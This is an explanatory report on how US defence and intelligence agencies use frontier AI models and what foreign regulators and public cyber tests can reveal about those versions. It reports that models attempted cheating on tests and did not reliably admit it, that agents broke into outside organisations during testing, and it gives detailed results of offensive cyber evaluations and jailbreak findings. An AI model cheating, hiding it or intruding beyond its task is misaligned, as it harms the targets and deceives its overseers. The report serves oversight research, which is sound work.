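# What tests of public AI models reveal about government and military use of frontier AI

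## How governments came to use frontier models on classified networks

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence models of its day. Most of those that governments buy are large language models, which companies train on very large amounts of text and other data until they can answer questions, write software and summarise documents. When connected to other tools, they can also carry out a series of tasks with little supervision. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok are the familiar public products.

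Since 2024 American intelligence and defence agencies have used such models too, some of them on classified networks (government computer networks that carry secret information). Other states have reason to care about this, because most have no frontier developer of their own, and a developer's host government (the government of the state where it has its headquarters) can obtain its models on terms that nobody else gets. Developers and public institutes test models before commercial release, and anyone with an account can test them afterwards, but neither kind of test covers what happens on a classified network. The United States has the fullest public record of such use.

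### One model, several versions

Training produces a large file of numbers, the model's weights, which can run on any sufficiently powerful computers. A developer can therefore sell one model in several forms. It can train the model further for a particular customer, add filters or leave them out, connect the model to a search engine or to a store of intercepted messages, and attach different terms of use. Two agencies that both have "Claude" may be using rather different systems.

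The best-documented example is Claude Gov, a line of models that Anthropic describes as custom built for national security customers. Details emerged in litigation. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), it is undisputed that the commercial Claude has three layers of protection: training to follow human values and intentions, monitoring software that detects harmful activity and sometimes intervenes, and a usage policy that binds the customer by contract. On Claude Gov, the only monitoring is a tool that records a risk score for each prompt. The tool cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The usage policy was also looser. By January 2026, the terms for the Department of Defense (which the current administration also calls the Department of War) allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence,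 offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

In 2025, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, were using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of their prompts. Anthropic had to work with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work. Testing those prompts on the public product that year would have shown how the agency's Claude behaved, but could well have given a false impression of the Pentagon's version.

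The Pentagon sorts its cloud systems by "Impact Level". Level 5 is for controlled unclassified information, which the government restricts but does not classify. Level 6 is for data classified up to secret, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026). Level 7, a label that Breaking Defense (2026) calls semi-official, covers top secret and other highly sensitive material. According to IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System*, the Pentagon's two main classified networks, SIPRNet and JWICS, are also air-gapped, meaning they have no connection to outside networks. A researcher with a public account therefore cannot query a model on them.

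### The American case, 2024 to 2026

On 7 November 2024 Anthropic announced a partnership with Amazon's cloud business and Palantir, a data-analysis company that has mainly served government and defence customers. The partnership offered the Claude 3 and 3.5 models to American intelligence and defence agencies inside Palantir's software, according to the press release in TechPowerUp's *Anthropic and Palantir Partner to Bring Claude AI Models to AWS* (2024). The system had a Level 6 rating, so it could hold secret data. The advertised uses were clerical and analytical. Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024) lists document review and help with urgent decisions, which officials would still have the authority to make.

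Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later claimed that his company was the first frontier developer on the government's classified networks. This is the company's own account, but the Pentagon has said much the same. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters in September 2026 that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model" and called this a mistake, as Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

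The department began to use Claude Gov in March 2025. That year its counterintelligence agency also cleared Anthropic's facilities for top secret work, after 18 months of vetting. On 14 July the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (CDAO, 2025). That amount is a spending limit, so it is weak evidence of how much work the companies did. The office said the aim was to build "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out several steps of a task by itself, for warfighting and intelligence as well as office work.

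In December 2025 the department opened GenAI.mil, a platform that gives all its staff access to commercial models at Level 5. Over 1.3 million people had used it within five months, according to the Department of War's *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies*. So most users worked on the unclassified side. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) notes that Anthropic was the only one of the platform's original partners with models in use on the classified side.

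The quarrel between the department and Anthropic began in autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The department told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses", a contract standard that lets the government use a model for anything the law permits. Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to write the lawful-use standard into every contract for AI services. Relations worsened after the American operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in which the military had used Claude, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026).

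At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree to supply Claude without restrictions. If the company refused, the department would either label it a "supply chain risk", a designation meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems, or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it. Amodei (2026) refused in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, and said the threats contradicted each other because one implied that Claude was dangerous and the other that it was essential. On the 27th, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Department of Defense up to six months to wind down. Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation the same afternoon and formalised it on 3 March.

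On the day of the break, OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the deal respected prohibitions on domestic mass surveillance and the principle of human responsibility for the use of force. The Intercept (2026) observed that the public had no proof of this. The military could not stop using Claude immediately. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported that American operations in Iran were still using Anthropic's products in mid-March, and that the department's chief AI officer expected it to take more than a month to begin moving off them.

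On 1 May 2026 the department announced agreements to bring frontier AI onto its Level 6 and Level 7 networks "for lawful operational use". The first reports, including Noury's, name seven companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Oracle joined later that day, so other accounts list eight. Some of the eight mainly supply chips or cloud computing. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some companies were already on contract while others were still settling details, and DefenseScoop could not establish which of them already had authorisation to run on classified networks. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from the announcement how many different models were handling secret data that spring.

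By September, about 90% of classified work had moved off Claude, according to Michael. He told reporters that this included everything on Maven, the military's data and targeting platform that Palantir runs, and that the remaining work would move by the end of the month. Vincent describes some of the models now in use as "military-tuned", so some government versions still differ from public products after Anthropic's departure.

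Two federal courts have disagreed about the designations, which rest on different statutes. The California court set one aside in August, and the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one on 25 September (National Law Review). Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court not to (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

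It is less clear whether Claude has left the Pentagon altogether. According to a second-hand account in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), CNBC asked Michael on 20 November, and he answered, "Not for sort of war activities", adding that it was not in use for supply chain work either. His answer does not rule out other work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cites press reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the department, was deploying Anthropic's Mythos model, offered for defensive cybersecurity, in April, weeks after the designation.

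### Capability, refusal and use

This history involves three questions that need separate answers: what a model can do, what it will refuse to do, and what the government uses it for.

Capability is the easiest for outsiders to study, since a government version is usually based on a model the public can try. Whether a model refuses a request depends on the version, as the health agency found, and a developer can change this without making the model more capable. Use depends on who gave the order, which databases the model could reach, and what somebody did with the output, all of which are outside the model.

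Anthropic's two remaining restrictions had different justifications. Amodei defended the limit on fully autonomous weapons mostly because, he wrote, today's models are not reliable enough to choose and attack targets alone. He opposed mass domestic surveillance because he feared that the models would do it well. Both restrictions were contractual promises and did not depend on Claude refusing anything.

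Tests of what a model can do and what it refuses to do don't establish how a military uses it. A capable model with no refusals may be used mostly for paperwork. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon adviser now at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research group, told DefenseScoop that much of the department's work consists of preparing briefing papers, filling out forms and formatting talking points, and that the models could help a great deal with it. A weak model can still be used dangerously, because an army can give it a task that it does badly. Kahn worried about automation bias, the tendency of people to hand too much over to machines.

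### What counts as misuse

In this report, misuse means use that breaks the host state's own law, international law, or a limit that the state or the developer has publicly accepted. The definition is narrow because not every military use is misuse, and a vague definition would be useless to an investigator. The same act can break one of these standards but not another.

Amodei points out, for example, that American agencies can already buy detailed records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. A language model could combine these records for a whole country, while a person would need months to do it for one neighbourhood. If both the purchase and the analysis are lawful, this mass surveillance of residents may not break the first standard. But OpenAI has publicly ruled out using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, so the same project run on its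 models would break the third standard.

Using an autonomous weapon is also misuse when the weapon selects and strikes a target without the human judgment that the state's own policy requires, or when the strike violates the law of armed conflict, for instance because the system cannot tell fighters from civilians. Autonomy alone does not make it misuse, and Amodei himself thinks that such weapons may prove critical to national defence. Misuse is harder to judge when an officer approves a model's list of targets at a few seconds apiece. The officer has formally decided, but an investigator would have to ask whether the officer exercised any judgment.

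The third case is use against domestic opponents. Suppose an agency gives a model the posts, donations and travel records of journalists and protest organisers, and asks which of them would be easiest to prosecute. In the United States, choosing people for prosecution because of what they say would violate the constitutional protection of speech. In many other countries, it would also break human rights treaties that the government has ratified. But models summarise, sort and rank information for ordinary businesses every day, so any single request may contain little for a model to refuse. The nearest public limit is another of OpenAI's, which bars high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit".

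Foreign governments are likely to have a complaint not covered above. The surveillance limit over which Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed protects Americans. Amodei supports using AI for lawful foreign intelligence, and the Pentagon's terms for Claude expressly allowed offensive cyber operations. If an American agency used a model to find a way into a German telephone company's network, Washington might regard the operation as lawful and even routine, while in Germany it might be a crime. States disagree about whether such an operation breaks international law, so it may or may not be misuse in the sense above. A foreign overseer, meaning a public body of another state or an international body that seeks to know how frontier AI is built and used, therefore has to keep its list of misuses separate from its list of uses that it simply opposes. An American assurance that every use was lawful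 could be true without resolving the German complaint.

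## What foreign testing bodies are allowed to examine

A European official who wanted to find out whether an American agency had used a frontier model against a German telephone company would first need a legal right to ask. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has the strongest such right. Its AI Office supervises companies that supply general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of work, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents and access to the models. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government body that tests frontier models, has no such powers and relies on developers' consent. Neither body has a clear right to examine a version that a developer built for another state's government.

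### The military exclusion in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems and general-purpose AI models separately. A system is a working product, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. A model is the trained component inside it, and one model may power thousands of systems. The rules for a system depend mostly on its purpose, while the rules for models apply to the company that supplies the model, whatever its customers do with it.

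According to the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*, Article 2(3) excludes AI systems from the Act "where and in so far" they are marketed, supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". This applies whether or not the system has been modified, and whether the user is an army or a private contractor. The Act also excludes systems that are not on the EU market but whose output is used in the EU exclusively for those purposes. If an American command drew up a target list with Claude and sent it to a base in Germany, the list would not bring the system under the Act.

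*Recital 24* in the Act's preamble (artificialintelligenceact.eu) gives two reasons for the exclusion. An EU treaty article leaves national security to the member states, and European defence policy has a special character and is subject to public international law. Both reasons concern European states, but the wording of the exclusion is not limited to them, so it covers American forces too.

Short summaries of the EU AI Act's exclusion for military, defence and national security purposes tend to make it narrower than it is. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, describes it in its *Frequently Asked Questions* as exempting systems "developed exclusively" for those purposes. *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024), a paper on the Act and geopolitical risk, similarly refers to systems designed exclusively for such purposes, and notes that the Act's duties still bind dual-use technology. But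 the exclusion also covers an army's use of an ordinary commercial chatbot solely for military planning, even though the chatbot was not developed for war.

According to DATUREX's *Recital 24*, if a company sells a system for both civilian and military purposes, the company must comply with the EU AI Act, but the army's own use of the system stays exempt. If an army later passes a military system to the police for ordinary law enforcement, the Act applies to the system from then on.

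A lot therefore depends on who decides that a purpose is "national security". An interior ministry that uses AI to pick protest organisers for prosecution could call the work law enforcement, which the Act covers, or national security, which it does not. An article on Verfassungsblog, a German constitutional law blog, argues that under the EU Court of Justice's case law, processing personal data for national security is exempt from data protection law only when purely governmental authorities do it. If that is right, a European data protection authority might be able to question a private company that does such work for a security service, even where the AI Office could not, though it would still have no access to foreign classified networks.

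The Act has no general exemption for foreign governments. Article 2(4) exempts a non-EU country's public authorities only when they cooperate with the EU or its members on law enforcement and offer adequate safeguards. An American civilian agency whose system produces output for use in the EU could therefore have duties under the Act, though the Commission seems very unlikely to enforce them against the US government.

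### Whether the exclusion also covers models

Article 2(3) refers only to "AI systems", while the article's paragraphs on scientific research and on development before release refer to "AI systems or AI models". The drafters evidently could have excluded models in Article 2(3) too, and the EU left its wording alone when it amended other parts of the article in 2026. If Article 2(3) does not exclude models, a developer that offers a model in the EU must obey the rules for models even if its largest customer is an army.

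The opposing argument is about purpose. If a French company trained a model only for the French army, any system built on it would be exempt, but on a literal reading the company would still have to document the model for the AI Office and publish a summary of its training data. Another sentence of Article 2(3) probably prevents this strange result, since nothing in the Act may affect the member states' powers over national security. But that sentence protects only member states, so an American developer could not rely on it on behalf of the Pentagon.

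The literal reading seems stronger for any model that also has civilian customers, including all the well-known American ones. The Court of Justice would make the final ruling.

For a version like Claude Gov, geography is probably a bigger obstacle than the exclusion. The rules for models apply to companies that place a model on the EU market, wherever they are based. A version that Anthropic supplies only to American agencies, on American networks, is not on that market in any ordinary sense.

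The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models treat anything a provider does to a model after the main training run as part of that model's life cycle, so further training by the same company does not create a new model. If Claude Gov came from the same run as a Claude model sold in the EU, the AI Office could argue that they are the same model and that the provider's EU duties also cover Claude Gov. But the guidelines are not binding, and they ordinarily spare companies new paperwork for every update, so using them to regulate the Pentagon's use of a model would be a bold step.

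If the AI Office examined a model used by both a German bank and an American military command, it could learn whether the model can find flaws in the software that runs a telephone network. That finding would also apply to the command's copy if its weights were nearly the same. The AI Office would learn nothing about how the command used its copy, and little about which requests that copy refuses.

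### What the Commission has been able to demand since August 2026

The duties on model providers took effect a year before the power to enforce them. According to the European Commission, during that year providers had to notify it when they knew they were developing one of the most advanced models, and the AI Office held technical discussions with them about how they handled risk.

The limits of this arrangement showed in spring 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted model (one offered only to selected customers). The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported in May that the Commission had held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic about Mythos without obtaining access, while OpenAI had volunteered access to its own restricted model, GPT-5.5 Cyber. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reported that Anthropic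 did offer Mythos to the EU's cybersecurity agency, and that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, promised that from August "requests for information and, where necessary, access to models will become mandatory".

*Article 91* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission require a provider to supply the documents the Act obliges it to keep, and any further information needed to judge whether it complies. *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself, after consulting a board of member states, if that information is insufficient or if the Office wants to investigate "systemic risks at Union level". In the Act, this phrase means, roughly, large-scale harm from the most capable models, including harm to public security.

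The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows evaluations to include access to source code, model weights, and the infrastructure that hosts the model, as well as the ability to inspect and alter the system's state while it runs. The Commission may ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It may also require the provider to switch off logging so that the company cannot watch what the evaluators are doing. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before formal proceedings begin.

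The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) gives the date as the 24th, and *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (Mondaq) gives it as the 29th. One set of requests covered safety, security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. The other went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright and training data. The documents were titled "Simple request for information", but a provider that ignores one or gives a misleading answer risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

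The requests have since become more pointed. In October, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reported that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents broke into outside organisations during testing. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had found them insufficient. By late November, the Commission was asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

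These incidents exposed another gap. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before release, and this time the text names models. Lawyers told reporters that this puts the companies' testing outside the Commission's authority. The Commission can respond that the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and that the agents reached real companies. Either way, the exclusion could also protect a developer that adapts a model with a defence ministry, at least until the ministry starts using it.

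If the Commission wanted to ask directly about a government version, its best grounds would probably be the security of the weights. The Act requires providers of the most capable models to protect them, and the hardware they run on, against theft. A copy on a government server could also be stolen, and if its weights are nearly the same as the commercial model's, Europeans have an interest in how well it is guarded. The Commission could reasonably ask how many such copies exist and who is responsible for them.

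Foreign regulators would have even more trouble getting answers about government and military use. American companies may not give them classified information, so a company that answered the EU's questions fully could be committing a crime under US law. Often the company would have little information to give anyway. Anthropic, for example, cannot see the risk scores for Claude Gov.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice does not extend the Commission's reach. The Code, a voluntary document published in July 2025, commits signatories to assess risks, protect their models and give outside evaluators access. Most of the relevant providers have signed it. Signing is one way to meet the Act's existing duties, and Mätzler notes that providers may meet them in other ways. Whether the Code covers a version made only for a government therefore depends on whether the Act does. A signatory could describe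 such a version in its reports to the AI Office, but it would have a good argument that it does not have to.

Even for commercial models, the Commission depends heavily on what companies tell it. Uuk summarises an open letter to EU leaders in which several civil society groups and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, complain that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to verify claims about computing power and test results, and to follow up its requests with evaluations. According to Agence Europe, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on safety, which suggests that its capacity to verify such claims is limited.

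### The UK AI Security Institute

UK AISI has a much weaker legal position but has sometimes had better access to models. The British government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, when it put more emphasis on national security and crime. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and is not a regulator. No statute entitles it to see a model. The government has signed memoranda of understanding with developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, but these record an intention to cooperate and are not enforceable.

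The Decoder reported that in May 2026, UK AISI was the only European body that had tested Mythos directly, while the Commission was still in talks about it. The comparison is a little unfair because the Commission's powers had not yet taken effect, but it is evidence that a developer may give access sooner to a technical body it trusts than to one that can fine it. However, under such trust-based access, the developer decides which version to provide and for how long, and can withdraw it.

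UK AISI appears never to have said publicly that it has tested Claude Gov or any other version built for a defence ministry. Its remit does not forbid such tests. To test Claude Gov, it would probably need consent from both the developer and the American government, because the model runs on American classified networks under an American contract. As a close ally, Britain might get that consent privately, but the findings would then almost certainly be secret and of no use to countries such as Germany or Brazil.

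### The treaty, the scientific report and the network of institutes

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law for signature in September 2024. The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU signed it on the first day. Under Article 3, "matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." A state also need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that those activities respect international law, including human rights law, and the state's democratic institutions.

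That condition matters when a government surveils journalists or protesters, because it cannot use the opt-out to claim that human rights law no longer applies. But the convention creates no inspectors. Its parties report periodically to a conference of their own representatives, and a government that regards a programme as a security matter can leave it out of the report.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews published research on general-purpose AI. It involves no testing of models and comes with no right of access to them, so a national security exclusion would hardly change the information available for it. It can discuss military versions only as far as other people have published something about them.

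Ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Commission, launched the international network of AI institutes in November 2024. The network is a forum for technical cooperation and is not based on a treaty. Its first joint test used Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights anyone could download. A member that had examined a government version of a model would have no duty to share the results, and its agreement with the host government would probably forbid sharing them.

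The table sets out what each body can reach.

| Body | Legal basis | Public models | Restricted models | Government versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission (AI Office) | AI Act, Articles 91 and 92; Regulation 2026/1755 | Can demand documents, then access up to the weights | The same, if the developer supplies the model in the EU | Reach over the model unsettled; exclusively military use is exempt |
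| UK AISI | No statute; voluntary agreements | Can test them, with or without the developer's help | With the developer's consent, as with Mythos | No right; would probably need the host government's consent too |
| Council of Europe convention | Treaty | No power to test | No power to test | Defence outside the treaty; national security optional, with conditions |
| *International AI Safety Report* | Mandate from participating governments | Reviews published research | Only what others publish | Only what others publish |
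| International network of AI institutes | Voluntary cooperation | Joint tests | Depends on each member's own access | No right of access |

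## What tests of public models show about government versions

No foreign body has a right to examine a government version, so an overseer has to start with the versions testers can access. Some of the testers' findings probably also apply to a copy on a classified network. How many apply depends on what the testers measured and which safeguards they switched off first.

### What testers measure before a release

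In pre-deployment testing, before a model's commercial release, UK AISI focuses on abilities that could cause serious harm, especially in cyber security, chemistry and biology. It also tries to get round the model's safeguards. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body that tests frontier models, has evaluated OpenAI's models in much the same fields, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

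Much of UK AISI's published work in 2026 concerns cyber attacks. Its simplest tests are puzzles in which a model must break into a target system and retrieve a hidden "flag". UK AISI grades them from tasks for a technically minded beginner, such as a data analyst, to those that need deep knowledge of the field. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives average pass rates at the expert level of 71.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and 52.4% for GPT-5.4. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April, gave Mythos Preview 73%. Its score differs by about four points between the two reports, so the three-point gap between it and GPT-5.5 means very little.

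Longer tests take place on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. "The Last Ones" is a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover. UK AISI estimates that it would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps across all ten, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

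UK AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, and its builders did not plant a route through it. The model starts on a machine with network access but no login details, and has to recover the scrambled password of the research systems' administrator. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports the counts as 11 out of 11 and 12 out of 12. UK AISI had expected no public model to do this in 2026, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del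 Reino Unido*.

The private security firm Irregular also tests models by having them attack current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaw. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra had a success rate of 63% on easy challenges and 30% on medium ones, compared with 14% and 15% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Developers report their own tests in system cards, the safety documents that accompany a release. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and amended it six days later, adding that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI explains why it decided the model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cyber ability. One reason was that Astra had built an attack that, when a web browser opened a file, escaped the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands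 on the computer.

A system card is best read as describing only the commercial release unless it names a government version and states what further training that version received, which filters ran on it and who could see the logs. UK AISI describes a smaller mismatch between tested and deployed models in the abstract of *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). It warns that it had disabled the cyber safeguards, so the results "do not reflect performance where safeguards are engaged". The abstract gives public deployment as an example of such a setting and does not mention government customers. Most of what the public knows about the safeguards on Claude Gov comes from a court order.

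### A rough minimum for ability

An American agency that runs GPT-6.2 Astra on its own network, with the same weights that UK AISI tested, should be able to get the same results if it gives the model similar tools and a similar budget and removes the same filters. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes UK AISI's description of its Zero Energy results as "a floor, not a ceiling". Those results should also apply fairly well on an air-gapped network, because UK AISI ran the whole test with the internet off.

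Test results from a public model may not apply to a government version if the agency's weights are different. Classified networks may carry an older model than the public one, or a smaller model that fits the available hardware. Further training for one purpose can also make a model worse at others. A shared product name doesn't show that the weights are the same, since developers can update a model without renaming it. To use a public test as evidence about a government version, an overseer therefore needs to know which weights the agency has, which the agency usually won't disclose.

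A test can also overstate what a model can do, because a model that exploits a fault in the test may appear to have solved a problem it avoided. In a study of cheating, which it defines as taking actions outside the scope of the task, UK AISI found that every model it had checked for this behaviour attempted it. The models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked, so testers have to check the records of each run. Outsiders who see only the score have to trust that the testers did this.

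The minimum applies only to performance on this test range, and a real telephone company might be a harder or easier target. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines but no security team watching them. Its builders had turned off one of Windows' main protections for stored passwords because it worked badly in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates. A mistake in the router settings also let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first. Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), cautioned that the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, and are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

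The router mistake matters less for an intelligence agency than for an ordinary criminal. Agencies spend years gaining footholds in foreign networks, so a test that starts the model inside the network roughly matches how an agency could use it. According to Mathur, UK AISI plans to test starting points both inside and outside the network in the next version of the range. The results from inside will probably be more relevant to government use.

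### Why the tests set no maximum

The simplest way to get more out of a model is to let it work for longer. Testers limit the number of tokens, the fragments of text a model reads and writes, in each attempt. On The Last Ones the limit was 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit, so UK AISI expects it would have done better with more tokens. A later UK AISI study found that raising such limits changes both how capable models look and how fast the field appears to be advancing.

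A defence ministry can afford to run a frontier model many times on the same task. The median successful run of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy cost $168, so a thousand such runs would cost about $168,000 at public prices. That is less than 0.1% of the $200 million ceiling on each of the Pentagon's 2025 AI contracts.

An agency can also give the model better software and skilled operators. UK AISI acknowledges that the models' results could improve with better scaffolding (the programs that let a model use tools, keep notes and divide up a job) or with a human steering the model. It did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. An agency with skilled hackers would be unlikely to leave the model to work alone, and the hackers and the model together may well be more dangerous than either alone.

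Secret data could also make a government version more capable. An intelligence service might give the model a plan of the target's network, a stolen password, or a software flaw that nobody else has found. Public testers can't measure what a model does with such material because they don't have it. Further training on secret material might improve the model too, and experiments with retrained models give some idea of how much.

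The government may also have a newer model. About a month after its April report on Mythos Preview, UK AISI tested a newer checkpoint, meaning a later saved state of the model's weights. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) quotes results showing that the new checkpoint finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in three of ten. No earlier model, including the previous Mythos checkpoint, had completed Cooling Tower, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Both checkpoints were called Mythos Preview, so anyone who had the April report and knew only that an agency was using "Mythos Preview" would have set the minimum for the model's capabilities too low by May.

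Outsiders can only guess how far ahead of public models a host government might be. One blog post, *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), puts the US government among Astra's first testers, but early access for testing is different from having the model for operations. Public trends allow a rough calculation. In December 2025 the British technology department (DSIT) reported, in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, that the length of some cyber tasks that models could complete unaided was doubling about every eight months. On that trend, an agency whose model was eight months ahead of the public ones could have it complete tasks twice as long. UK AISI has since found that the doubling has sped up. If it now takes four months, the same lead would mean tasks four times as long. Overseers can use these figures for planning, but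 they aren't an upper limit, because the lead is unknown and the trend may not hold.

### What ten attempts can establish

Even for the public model, "three out of ten" is imprecise. The model has some underlying success rate, the share of attempts that would succeed if UK AISI ran the test thousands of times, and ten attempts give only a rough estimate of it.

A standard way to express the uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval. For three successes in ten, the exact method for small samples gives an interval of about 7% to 65%. Three or more successes would happen only about 2.5% of the time if the true success rate were 7%, as would three or fewer if it were 65%. That result is compatible with a model that usually fails and with one that succeeds about two times in three. Six successes in ten give an interval of about 26% to 88%.

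| Model and range | Successes | 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones | 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |
| Mythos Preview, April, on The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint, on The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 72% to 100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

The intervals for the two Mythos checkpoints overlap a great deal. If the checkpoints were equally good, chance alone would split their nine successes in twenty attempts at least as unevenly as six to three about 37% of the time. Cooling Tower is better evidence that the newer checkpoint had improved, since its predecessor had come nowhere near the end. The Astra results are much firmer, because a model with a true success rate of 50% would have only about a 1 in 4,000 chance of finishing all twelve runs.

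The low end of an interval is less reassuring to a foreign overseer than it looks, because an agency can try again. If the true rate were 7% and attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be about one in two after ten attempts and three in four after twenty. Real attempts aren't independent, since a failed one may alert the target, and a watchful security team would cut the odds considerably. Even so, a model that usually fails in a test can still be very useful to a patient agency.

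The interval reflects only uncertainty about the weights and setup that UK AISI tested. If the agency uses different weights or a different setup, running the public model a thousand times would narrow the interval without making it more accurate for the government version.

### Refusals and filters

UK AISI turns off the cyber safeguards for its ability tests, so they are a better guide to a government version than any test a researcher could run through a public account. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* reports that neither of the two models that caused trouble during a cyber test in late July was on sale in the configuration the institute used. OpenAI confirms that UK AISI had disabled the filters on GPT-5.6 Sol to measure its underlying ability.

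UK AISI tests the safeguards separately. DSIT reported in a December 2025 release that testers needed several hours to find a universal jailbreak (a general way around a model's safety rules), up from minutes for the previous model generation. They still found a way around the safeguards of every system they tested. These results help in judging the risk from a criminal with a public account, but they have little bearing on an agency that doesn't need a jailbreak because the developer has agreed to remove the filter.

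Even commercial customers don't all get the same safeguards. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI said that UK AISI had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra and that the released model had stricter protection. Customers who want broader access must pass an extra security review. If a company will change what its model refuses for a vetted business, a refusal on the public product is poor evidence of what the same model would refuse for a defence ministry.

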